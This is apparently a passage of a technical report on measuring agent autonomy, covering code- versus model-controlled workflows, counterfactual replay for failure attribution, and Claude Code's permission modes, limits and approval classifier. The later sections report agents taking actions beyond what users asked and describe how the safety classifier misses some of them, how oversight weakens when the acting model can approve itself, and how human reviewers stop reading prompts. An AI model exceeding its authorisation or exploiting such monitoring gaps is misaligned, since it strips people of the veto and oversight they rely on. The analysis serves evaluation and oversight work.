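| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Code | 96.6% | 90.2% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Model | 96.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Code | 96.9% | 91.0% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Model | 96.4% | 93.7% | 95.8% |
| Grok-Code-Fast-1 | Code | 96.1% | 87.2% | 95.1% |
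| Grok-Code-Fast-1 | Model | 95.8% | 90.6% | 94.1% |

The last column is the 5th percentile over repeated runs of each program, averaged over the programs.

Code control matched slightly more tests, but model control produced more fully correct translations with all three models. Both can be true because model control failed less often but missed more tests when it failed. With Claude under code control, 9.8% of runs failed, and runs missed 3.4% of their tests on average. If successful runs match every test, all the missed tests come from failed runs, so the average failed run missed about 35% of its tests. Under model control, it missed about 44%. The same calculation gives 34% under code control and 57% under model control for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and 30% and 45% for Grok.

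Lwin and Kumar have little evidence for their conclusion that code control is also more stable from run to run. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the drop from the average to the worst runs is 0.7 points under code control and 0.6 under model control. Only Grok shows a clear advantage for code control, with a drop of 1.0 points against 1.7 under model control. The paper doesn't give the number of repeat runs or any margins of error. Its counts of passed tests are also unreliable, since the rows for code control add up to 9,084 but the total row gives 9,006.

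The difference in token use is much larger. On the most demanding groups of programs, model control often used 1.75 to 2.25 million tokens per successful translation, compared with about 400,000 to 700,000 under code control.

### Putting the whole procedure in the prompt

A second comparison favored letting the model keep track of the flowchart. In *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026) wrote flowcharts for three kinds of customer conversation: booking travel (14 nodes), fixing problems with Zoom (14 nodes) and processing insurance claims (55 nodes). In one condition, LangGraph tracked the position in the flowchart and showed the model only the current node's instructions. In the other, the model had the whole flowchart in its system prompt and tracked its own position.

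Each condition had 200 conversations per flowchart. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the agent, and Claude Sonnet also played the customer and graded the conversations from 1 to 5. A conversation failed if it scored 3 or less for task success.

| Task | Condition | Task success (standard deviation) | Failed | Model calls | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | Whole procedure in prompt | 4.53 (0.80) | 11.5% | 8.7 | 27,687 | $0.103 |
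| Travel | LangGraph | 4.17 (1.09) | 24.0% | 10.8 | 17,645 | $0.077 |
| Zoom | Whole procedure in prompt | 4.92 (0.28) | 0.5% | 6.9 | 21,429 | $0.076 |
| Zoom | LangGraph | 4.62 (0.72) | 9.0% | 9.4 | 12,517 | $0.054 |
| Insurance | Whole procedure in prompt | 4.78 (0.58) | 5.0% | 10.0 | 68,132 | $0.223 |
| Insurance | LangGraph | 4.42 (1.01) | 17.0% | 17.3 | 42,876 | $0.174 |

The differences in failure rate are 12.5, 8.5 and 12 percentage points, with margins of error of about 7, 4 and 6, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. They also don't depend only on having Claude as the grader. When GPT-4.1 graded the same conversations, its grades favored the prompt on 11 of 15 comparisons and LangGraph on none, although the prompt's advantage in naturalness nearly disappeared.

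Lwin and Kumar report a cost of more than $140 per successful COBOL translation for one group of programs under model control. That figure is doubtful, because at the study's prices ($3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens), even 2.25 million output tokens would cost only $34. The ratio between their two conditions is more believable than the dollar amounts.

In the LangGraph condition that Dennis and colleagues tested, an extra model call picked the next node at every decision point. By the test used for the ticket router, a model therefore decided those branches in both conditions. The conditions differed mainly in how much of the procedure the model saw and whether the choice took a separate call, so "obsoletes" is too strong a word for what was tested.

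The example transcripts also don't show that LangGraph caused the failures. In both Zoom examples, the simulated customer's microphone wasn't working and the agent suggested checking the browser's permission. One customer found that the permission was off, turned it on and was satisfied. The other replied that it was already on, so the same advice could not work. Chance differences like this should roughly even out over 200 conversations, but they make single transcripts poor evidence.

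### Why the results differ

Both studies used procedures that people knew in advance, so the difference isn't simply between fixed and open-ended tasks. In the COBOL pipeline, code could settle the branches, for example by checking whether the model had modified a file. In a travel booking, code has to call a model to judge whether the customer likes the options. The LangGraph condition was therefore restricted to a fixed order without saving model calls by settling branches in code.

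The model-controlled conditions also differed. Dennis and colleagues gave the model a complete procedure to follow and no tools. Lwin and Kumar gave it tools without specifying the order in which to use them, and a model that has to discover the order by trying tools is likely to use many more tokens.

In a third comparison, Wang and colleagues got results in the opposite direction from Dennis and colleagues. They ran their AgentSPEX workflows both with the harness enforcing them and with the workflows only placed in the prompt. On 403 questions about AI research papers, GPT-5 scored 43.7% with enforcement and 33.8% with the workflow in the prompt, a difference of 9.9 points, plus or minus about 7. The workflow in the prompt even did worse than a single prompt with no workflow (37.2%). On a 90-question chemistry test, the scores were 83.3% with enforcement and 77.8% with the workflow in the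 prompt, a difference of only five answers.

AgentSPEX also controls what the model sees at each step. That could help when the material is a long research paper and hurt when it is a conversation whose earlier turns matter. If so, these two studies measured the effect of context more than that of control. A cleaner experiment would vary the two separately, using four conditions in which either code or the model chooses the next step and the model sees either the whole history or only the current step. All three studies also used models from 2025, and newer ones may follow a written procedure more reliably.

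### Changing one choice

These comparisons give one result for a whole arrangement, so they can't show which branches produced it. To test a single branch, an experimenter can restart a saved run there:

1. Restore the files, data and conversation to their state just before the choice.
2. Repeat the original choice and let the agent finish, several times.
3. Substitute another option, or whatever a fixed rule would pick, and let the agent finish the same number of times.
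4. Subtract the averages.

```
effect = mean outcome after the substitute − mean outcome after the original
```

Suppose a coding agent has found a likely bug and chooses to run the tests before editing. Its developer wants to know whether a rule that always edits first would do as well. After the original choice, 28 of 40 continuations fix the bug (70%). After the substitute, 18 of 40 do (45%). The effect is −25 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of

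```
1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 40 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 40)  =  0.21
```

or 21 points. The rule probably does worse here, by anywhere from 4 to 46 points. With ten continuations on each side, the margin would be 42 points and the result would be useless. A margin of 5 points would take about 700 on each side. The result also applies only to this saved state, so judging the rule in general requires repeating the test on many tasks and resampling whole tasks to get the margin.

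Step 2 is necessary even though the original run already has a result, because repeating the same action can lead to a different result. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) restarted 62 failed runs at random steps with the agent's own action, and 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without step 2, we would wrongly attribute such recoveries to the substituted action.

Canale and Soulis used a simulated online retailer and asked 13 models to read each failed run and propose one replacement action. In one case, an agent handling compensation for late deliveries had sent the customer an inadequate email. These are four of the proposals, with five continuations on each side:

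| Step | Proposed replacement | Successes after it | Successes after the original | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | Send a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 points |
| 34 | Look up one of the orders | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 points |
| 34 | Look up a different order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 points |
| 42 | Refund a different amount | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 points |

The agent's chance of recovering without help varied from step to step, so the baseline has to come from the same step as the replacement. Five continuations also give only a rough estimate for a single case. A standard method for small samples gives a 95% interval of about 19 to 96 points for the 80-point increase. Over all 62 failures, the best model's replacements raised the success rate by 51.3 points, with an interval of 40 to 63.

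*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) gives an example of a single pair of continuations. A coding agent read a test file at turn 3 and later fixed a numerical bug, but when it read the documentation instead, the fix failed. According to the paper, one such pair doesn't establish that the choice mattered, since the second continuation might have failed anyway.

### Restoring the same state

A replay is reliable only if the restored state is complete. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. The restored copies passed a check that they were identical to the originals. However, 9 of the 24 continued differently from the live run when the tool failure rate was 5%, and 20 did when it was 20%. The snapshots omitted the current position in the sequence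 of random numbers that decides which tool calls fail. Saving and restoring that position removed every difference.

The restored copies all agreed with each other, so an experimenter can find the problem only by comparing an unchanged copy with the live run. These tests used a fixed policy and no model, and the final results never differed, so it is unclear how much such errors matter for a real agent.

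Shah (2026) notes in *Causal Agent Replay* that hosted models can give different answers to the same input even at the setting meant to remove randomness, so each side of the comparison needs many continuations. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document from a search agent's results, replays the rest of the run, and attributes every change in the agent's behavior to the deletion. That inference is safe only if the agent would have repeated the original run exactly with the document left in.

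### When later choices get in the way

Replaying an early choice also redraws every later one, which can make an irrelevant step look decisive. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, demonstrates this with a small mathematical model of an agent in which one step has no influence on the outcome and a later retrieval step largely determines it. The original run scores 1. Redrawing the irrelevant step and letting the run continue lowers the average score to 0.5, because the retrieval is redrawn too. Redrawing the retrieval itself also gives 0.5, so both steps have a measured effect of −0.5 relative to the original score.

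Shah solves this by naming the latest step whose effect is still distinguishable from zero, since the outcome is settled after that point. In Mahale's example, that step is the tool call that carries out the retrieved instruction, not the retrieval that returned it. Repeating the original choice, as in step 2, is a simpler solution. By Mahale's formulas, the average after the original irrelevant choice is also 0.5, so redrawing that choice has an effect of 0. The average after the original retrieval is 0.95, so redrawing the retrieval has an effect of −0.45.

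Later choices can also hide the effect of an early one. If an agent opens the wrong file, notices and opens the right one, it may still fix the bug, and the only trace of the mistake is two extra turns. Experimenters should therefore compare the number of turns as well as the success rate. They could also isolate the direct effect of the early choice by forcing every later step to match the original run. But in Mahale's example, once the early choice changes, the agent would make the forced later choice only one time in ten.

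Some runs fail only if the agent makes two mistakes, such as misreading a policy and skipping a final check. Correcting either mistake prevents the failure, so each appears fully responsible, and their measured effects add up to twice the total. Shah divides the credit using Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over all the combinations of other steps that could be held fixed. In a simulated case of this kind, the two steps received 0.44 and 0.45, close to an even split of the true total of 0.91. Calculating Shapley values takes many more continuations than testing one branch.

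### States the agent would never reach

If the model always makes the same choice, resampling it can't show whether the choice affects the result, so the experimenter has to force a different one. This may put the agent in a situation it would never have created itself. For example, a coding agent that always reads a file before editing it may behave strangely after being forced to edit without reading. Its failure would show little about its normal runs, but would still be relevant to a developer who plans to impose such edits by rule. The experimenter should report how often the model picks the forced option by itself, so that readers can tell whether the result applies to normal runs or only to an imposed rule.

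Changing the agent's history without changing the world causes a similar problem. If someone deletes a mistaken refund from the history but leaves it in the company's records, the agent continues from a combination of history and records that no real run could produce. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend restarting the run from before the event or changing the history and the world together.

### Actions that can't be undone

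No one can undo an email to a customer or a real payment. Shah's demonstrations use only mock tools. Canale and Soulis used a simulation in which every tool is predictable, and before each test they repeated all the earlier actions and checked that every result matched. A company could do something similar with a copy of its database and a fake mail server, but it would still have to invent a customer's reply to a changed email.

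In a second experiment, Canale and Soulis had a supervising model watch each run and replace at most one irreversible action before it took effect, without knowing whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it reviewed finished failures, but by only 30.6 when it supervised the same runs live. For the other three models tested in both roles, the difference between roles was within the margin of error.

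### Finding the decisive step

A 60-step run has too many branches to replay them all, so researchers have tried to predict which one matters. They usually look for the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. In Who&When, a 2025 collection of failed runs with human labels, the best method named the exact step only about 14% of the time, according to Shah. *AgenTracer* trained a small model on replayed runs and on runs with deliberately inserted errors, and that model outperformed much larger general models by up to 18 percentage points. *FALAT* (2026) scored 29.1% on the harder, hand-crafted part of Who&When, where an earlier method scored 17.0%.

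*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looks for the step that caused a failure by tracing how information passes from step to step. It reports 52.7% accuracy on all 184 runs in the older collection and 80.3% on 300 runs from the newer *Who&When Pro*. Much of the higher score is due to the newer benchmark, since the same model scored 69.7% there, and 17.9% on the older collection, when it was simply shown the whole run and asked for the step. According to *ReCast* (2026), the newer benchmark inserts an error into a successful run and keeps the run only if it then fails. This makes its labels much more trustworthy, but inserted errors may be easier to spot than an agent's own.

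A method can also score well against labels by guessing. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step matched the label 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of customer-service runs. Most of these agents had given up early, and the labeling convention was to mark the point where they gave up. Replay confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%), and the proportion ranged from 0% to 87.4% across other agents and benchmarks.

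Their test counts a step as decisive only if no later actions could still reach the goal. When an agent gives up, the goal is still reachable, so the test counts no step as decisive. But the model chose to give up, and replacing that choice with another tool call might rescue the run. A replay with the same agent can detect this, because it measures what the agent would actually do next. Naming the last step as decisive doesn't do well in such a replay. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to change the final step, the gain fell from 45.2 points to 28.1.

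A successful correction doesn't identify the original cause either. If an agent skips a policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40, making it read the policy and correcting the refund can each save the run. Either result is useful for deciding where to put a check in code.

### Sequence in code or in the model

The best evidence for keeping the sequence in code comes from the COBOL comparison, where doing so used up to 3.5 times fewer tokens with nearly the same average accuracy. The AgentSPEX result on research papers suggests that a model may follow a written workflow poorly unless the harness enforces it. A fixed order, as in Agentless, is also predictable.

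The best evidence for letting the model decide the sequence is that failure rates were lower when it did so in all three of Dennis and colleagues' tasks. The COBOL comparison also supports this, because every model produced more translations that were fully correct when it had control. Anthropic's reports from companies that merged subagents into one loop support the same conclusion but include no figures.

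Code seems the better choice when it can check the condition, as with a test that passes or fails, and when a partly wrong result is still useful. When the condition depends on what a customer means, a model has to judge it anyway, and showing that model the whole procedure probably helps more than having code route it node by node. Developers can check individual branches by replay. If a rule does as well as the model across many tasks, and the margin of error is small enough to rule out a drop in performance they would care about, moving that branch into code saves a model call.

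## Checking limits, approvals and actual use

A model may choose every step of a run and still be unable to publish its work, because a rule in the harness blocks the publish command. If the model never tries to publish, the rule doesn't affect model share, since the count leaves out guards that don't interrupt the run. Limits therefore need a separate list, which can record what each one restricts, who set it, who can lift it, what enforces it and how many runs it interrupted.

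Claude Code has most of the common kinds:

| Limit | Example | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | An organisation turns workflows off | Code |
| Deny rule | No web searches | Code, whatever the other settings |
| Ask rule | Ask before every push | A person |
| Usage limit | A subscription's token allowance | Code, which can pause a workflow until the allowance resets |
| Cap on subagents | 1,000 in one workflow run | Code |
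| Size guideline | Aim for few subagents | Nothing, since it is advice to the model |
| Size warning | More than 25 subagents, or a projected 1.5 million tokens | A person, if one notices and stops the run |

According to Anthropic, a prompt that calls for a larger job overrides the size guideline, and the warning doesn't pause anything, so neither is a cap. Step and spending limits, like those in mini-swe-agent, belong on the same list.

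Some limits don't appear in a trace. Barbaste and colleagues found that when a user denies a tool completely in OpenCode, the harness removes it from the list the model receives. The model then never requests the tool, so the trace contains no denied requests. Someone who saw only the trace might conclude that the model had the tool and chose not to use it.

### Rules that exist only as text

Many users write their limits as instructions in CLAUDE.md, a text file that Claude Code loads into the model's context. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, collected 481 of these files from public projects and checked whether Claude Code had a built-in control for each security rule in them. Only about 4% to 16% of the rules had one, depending on how closely the control had to match the rule. For example, a deny rule can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" by blocking that command, but no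 built-in control can enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens" because none reads what a commit contains.

Yan's method found about two-thirds of the security rules in the files, so the percentages apply only to those. They also include controls that developers may not have switched on, so the share of rules that built-in controls actually enforce can only be lower. A rule that exists only as text should not be listed as a limit enforced by code, because the model decides whether to follow it, as with Ark's instruction to read a file before changing it.

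Claude Code's default mode is an intermediate case. A second model reviews many of the main model's actions and receives the contents of CLAUDE.md. It also treats a remark such as "don't push" as a reason to block a push. But Anthropic warns that this protection can disappear if the harness shortens the history and drops the message, and recommends a deny rule for a firm guarantee.

### Who approves a workflow

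Launching a workflow hands over a lot of work at once, so it is a good point to check who can veto the run. When Claude writes a workflow script and a person is at the terminal, Claude Code can show a prompt that lists the planned phases. The user can start the run, cancel it, view the script first or open it in an editor. Whether the prompt appears depends on the permission mode, the setting for which actions Claude can take without asking.

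| How Claude Code is running | Does a person approve the launch? |
|---|---|
| Manual mode, or the mode that accepts file edits | Yes, unless the user has waived the prompt for that saved workflow |
| Auto mode | The first time only |
| Auto mode with ultracode on | No |
| Bypass mode | No |
| Non-interactive run | No, unless the application running Claude Code asks someone |

Suppose a user launches 40 newly written workflows over a month. In manual mode, the user approves all 40, because Anthropic doesn't offer the waiver for a script that Claude has just written. In auto mode, a user who has never launched a workflow approves one of the 40, or none with ultracode on. The share of control flow decided by the model inside each workflow could be the same in all three cases.

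An approval also doesn't show that anyone read the script, since the user can press "Yes" after seeing only the phases. The record should therefore list separately whether a person approved the launch and whether a person opened the script. After the user approves the launch, the subagents' tool calls still go through the permission rules.

A non-interactive run, such as one that a scheduled job starts, has no terminal prompt, so something else has to approve the launch of a workflow. This can be a permission rule that allows workflows, a hook (a program that the user attaches to tool calls), a classifier, or the application that started Claude Code. In current versions, these runs start in manual mode unless someone sets another mode, and Claude Code denies a call that needs approval if nothing approves it. The absence of a prompt therefore doesn't show whether a workflow started, because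 it starts at once in bypass mode but doesn't start in a non-interactive run with default settings. Barbaste and colleagues report that OpenCode also rejects every request for approval when nobody is there to answer.

### When a second model approves

Auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow an action. It became the default on Anthropic's individual and team plans in August 2026, and later versions extended it to interactive sessions on every plan.

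Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design, from March. Where possible, code settles actions that match a permission rule, and reading files or editing them inside the project needs no review. Most other actions go to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls but not Claude's explanations, so that Claude can't persuade it to approve an action. A quick first pass either allows or flags each action, and a slower second pass reconsiders only the flagged ones.

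The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. That is a serious weakness in a substitute for a person's approval, because approval is supposed to establish consent.

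People did much worse in a later comparison. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one permission prompt showed a dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Of the 116 commands the classifier allowed, the testers refused six. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

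The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than ordinary users. Anthropic also benefits when customers let its agents run for longer. Still, the test environment alone doesn't explain the decline over a session, which suggests that people stop reading prompts when there are many. Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

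Model share changes little when the veto passes from a person to a classifier. Suppose a run has 40 model choices, ten of them need approval, and a person refuses two. An approval that lets the run continue is a silent guard, so only the refusals count, and the model share is 40/42, or 95%. If a classifier makes the same ten decisions, the share is 42/42, or 100%. The share rises by only five points, although the person has lost the veto over all ten actions. A measurer should therefore also report vetoes separately, stating that a person reviewed all ten actions in the first run and none in the second.

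The veto entry should also name the reviewing model. Claude Code normally uses Claude Sonnet 5, but if that model is unavailable it can fall back on the one running the session, so the same model may both propose an action and approve it. Barbaste and colleagues describe a related option in OpenHands, where the agent rates the risk of its own actions and a policy can then ask a person to confirm only the risky ones. The acting model therefore helps decide whether a person gets a veto, although OpenHands can combine the model's rating with fixed checks in code and use the most cautious result.

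Reviews also differ in scope. When Claude writes a program in Claude Code's Code Mode, the classifier reviews the program once but not the individual tool calls inside it. Permission rules still apply to those calls. The program that handled 200 expense claims would get one review for its 230 calls. For subagents, the classifier reviews the task before the subagent starts, then its actions, and finally its report. If it flags the report, Claude still receives it with a warning attached.

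Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total. In March, a non-interactive run ended at that point because there was nobody to ask. Now Claude continues such a run without the blocked action, so a measurer has to check the version before recording these blocks as a way for a run to stop.

### What production teams allow

Permissions show what a model may do, but only data on deployed systems can show how much of that authority people hand over in practice. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025 about why teams build agents, how they build and evaluate them, and what goes wrong. The main survey results cover the 86 systems in production or pilot use.

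Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed used workflows whose main steps people had defined in advance. In one, an agent that prepares insurance approvals always looks up the coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, though it works independently within each step. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and that agent ran in a sandbox with strict automated checks. The teams said they gave up some capability to make their systems more reliable and easier to control.

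In the survey, 68% of systems ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Sixty respondents answered that question, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. This one wasn't random, since the respondents came from conferences, an online course and the researchers' professional networks.

The number of steps an agent takes doesn't show whether the model chose them, although Pan and colleagues treat low step counts as evidence of fixed workflows. A model could freely pick five tools and then return to the user, and one pipeline in the interviews has more than 20 subtasks in a set order. The interviews are stronger evidence on control flow, and the survey's step counts are better read as a measure of how often people get a chance to intervene.

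### What users approve

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. It examines how much autonomy people give agents, how this changes with experience, and how risky the agents' actions are. New users let Claude run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

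Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That seems plausible, though experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. Either way, counting only approvals would miss part of the control that people keep. An interruption should have its own row, with a person as the settler, even though the model requested nothing.

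Turn length is a poor measure of a model's authority. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. But turns also get shorter when the model runs faster and longer when a test suite is slow, and neither changes how much the model decides.

Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from agents that other companies built on its models. About 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Claude made these classifications and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper bound. Both percentages are shares of calls, so an agent that makes 100 calls per run counts 20 times as much as one that makes five.

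By August, Anthropic had newer figures for Claude Code, which showed that users approved 97% of permission prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Most requests are probably harmless, so the 97% approval rate alone doesn't show that users were careless. But they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they seem to consider a whole plan more carefully than a single command.

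These figures predate the change of default. A user who never touches the settings now gets a classifier's review instead of the prompts they would have had in February, so the 20% and 40% are a baseline and don't describe current use. Anthropic has since published another study, of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, but it also ends before the change.

### What configuration files show

In *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, Galster, Abubakar and colleagues (2026) studied how developers configure five coding tools. They searched public GitHub projects for eight kinds of configuration, including instruction files, permission settings, hooks and subagent definitions. They found 2,926 projects and kept 2,853 after removing false hits such as empty files and copies of other people's software. About 91% had instruction files, but only 131 (5%) defined subagents and 158 (6%)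 had skills. Most skills were plain text with no scripts.

*A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up a month later, found 4,738 projects with configuration files. The share of projects with these files rose from 9% to 13%, but the follow-up also included younger projects and used different activity thresholds, so the increase can't be attributed to wider adoption alone. Among the 2,525 projects set up for Claude Code, 16.4% had a settings file, 6.8% defined subagents and 3.8% had hooks.

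Claude Code has built-in subagent types that need no file, so finding few subagent files doesn't show that few users delegate to subagents. The files also leave out the most important permission setting, which is whether the user has chosen auto or bypass mode. Claude Code ignores a project's settings file if it selects either mode as the default, so users have to choose them in their own settings or when they start the program, and a search of public projects can't find that choice.

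A measurer can still learn a good deal about one deployment from its settings file. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) includes the file it used for Claude Code. The file lets the agent edit files and run shell commands without approval inside a sandbox, but blocks web searches, common download commands and access to several files that hold credentials. A measurer can use these settings to fill in most of the list of limits before looking at any runs.

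### Why these figures differ from surveys of code

Rombaut classified nine of 13 coding agents as model-driven, while 16 of the 20 production teams used fixed workflows. Both findings can be true because they cover different software. A coding agent can quickly check its work by running the tests. According to Pan and colleagues, the insurance agent's errors may show up only later, as financial losses or delayed approvals for patients, so its developers have more reason to set the steps in advance and have people check the results.

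The studies also count different things. A survey of code counts each product once, however many users it has, while Anthropic's usage data give the most weight to the heaviest users. Source code also shows where a person could refuse an action, but not how often anyone does. Claude Code's manual mode, for example, lets the user veto most shell commands, but someone who looked only at the 97% approval rate might say that the model nearly always decides what happens.

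### Offered, configured and exercised

These disagreements are easier to handle if a report gives three numbers for the model's authority to act without a person's approval:

- **Offered:** what the product allows under its most permissive supported settings
- **Configured:** what this installation allows
- **Exercised:** what the model actually did in the recorded runs

The checks of limits, approvals and actual use should all use the same list of actions. Suppose a company installs a coding agent that can take 12 kinds of action, and its settings can let the model take any of them without asking. The company allows seven without approval: reading, searching and editing files, running tests, running other local commands, committing changes and starting subagents. It requires a person's approval for installing packages, pushing code, opening pull requests and starting workflows, and it denies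 web access.

Over 200 runs, the model uses five of the seven permitted kinds of action. It never commits a change or starts a subagent. It makes 60 requests for approval, covering packages, pushes and pull requests, and people grant 58 of them.

| Authority | Evidence | Kinds of action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered | Documentation and source code | 12 of 12 | 100% |
| Configured | Settings in force during the runs | 7 of 12 | 58% |
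| Exercised | Traces | 5 of 12 | 42% |

The approval rate, 58 of 60, should appear next to the table. A reader who thinks people approved those requests without looking could add the three kinds of action they cover, raising the exercised figure from 42% to 67% (eight of 12). The number of actions matters as well. If the agent took or requested 9,000 actions in the same runs, 8,940 of them (99%) never went to a person, because reading and editing are far more common than pushing code.

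Even if the exercised figure is low, the model may use its remaining permissions on other tasks. Perhaps none of the 200 tasks was large enough to need a subagent, but the next one will be. The report should describe the tasks, as it should when reporting entropy. It should also give model share separately, since two agents with the same permissions may differ in how freely the model can order its steps.

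The exercised figure can't exceed the configured one, so comparing the two is a simple check on the data. If the listed limits rule out web access but a trace shows the agent fetching a web page, either someone changed the settings or the list is wrong. In Claude Code, a user can change the permission mode during a session, so the measurer needs the mode at the time of each action, not just at the start.

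Suppose the company replaces its approval prompts with a classifier. The agent's model can then take 11 of the 12 kinds of action without a person's approval, although the classifier, itself a model, can block four of them. The configured figure therefore rises from 58% to 92%. If the classifier approves the same 58 requests, the exercised figure rises from 42% to 67%, even though the agent does the same work.
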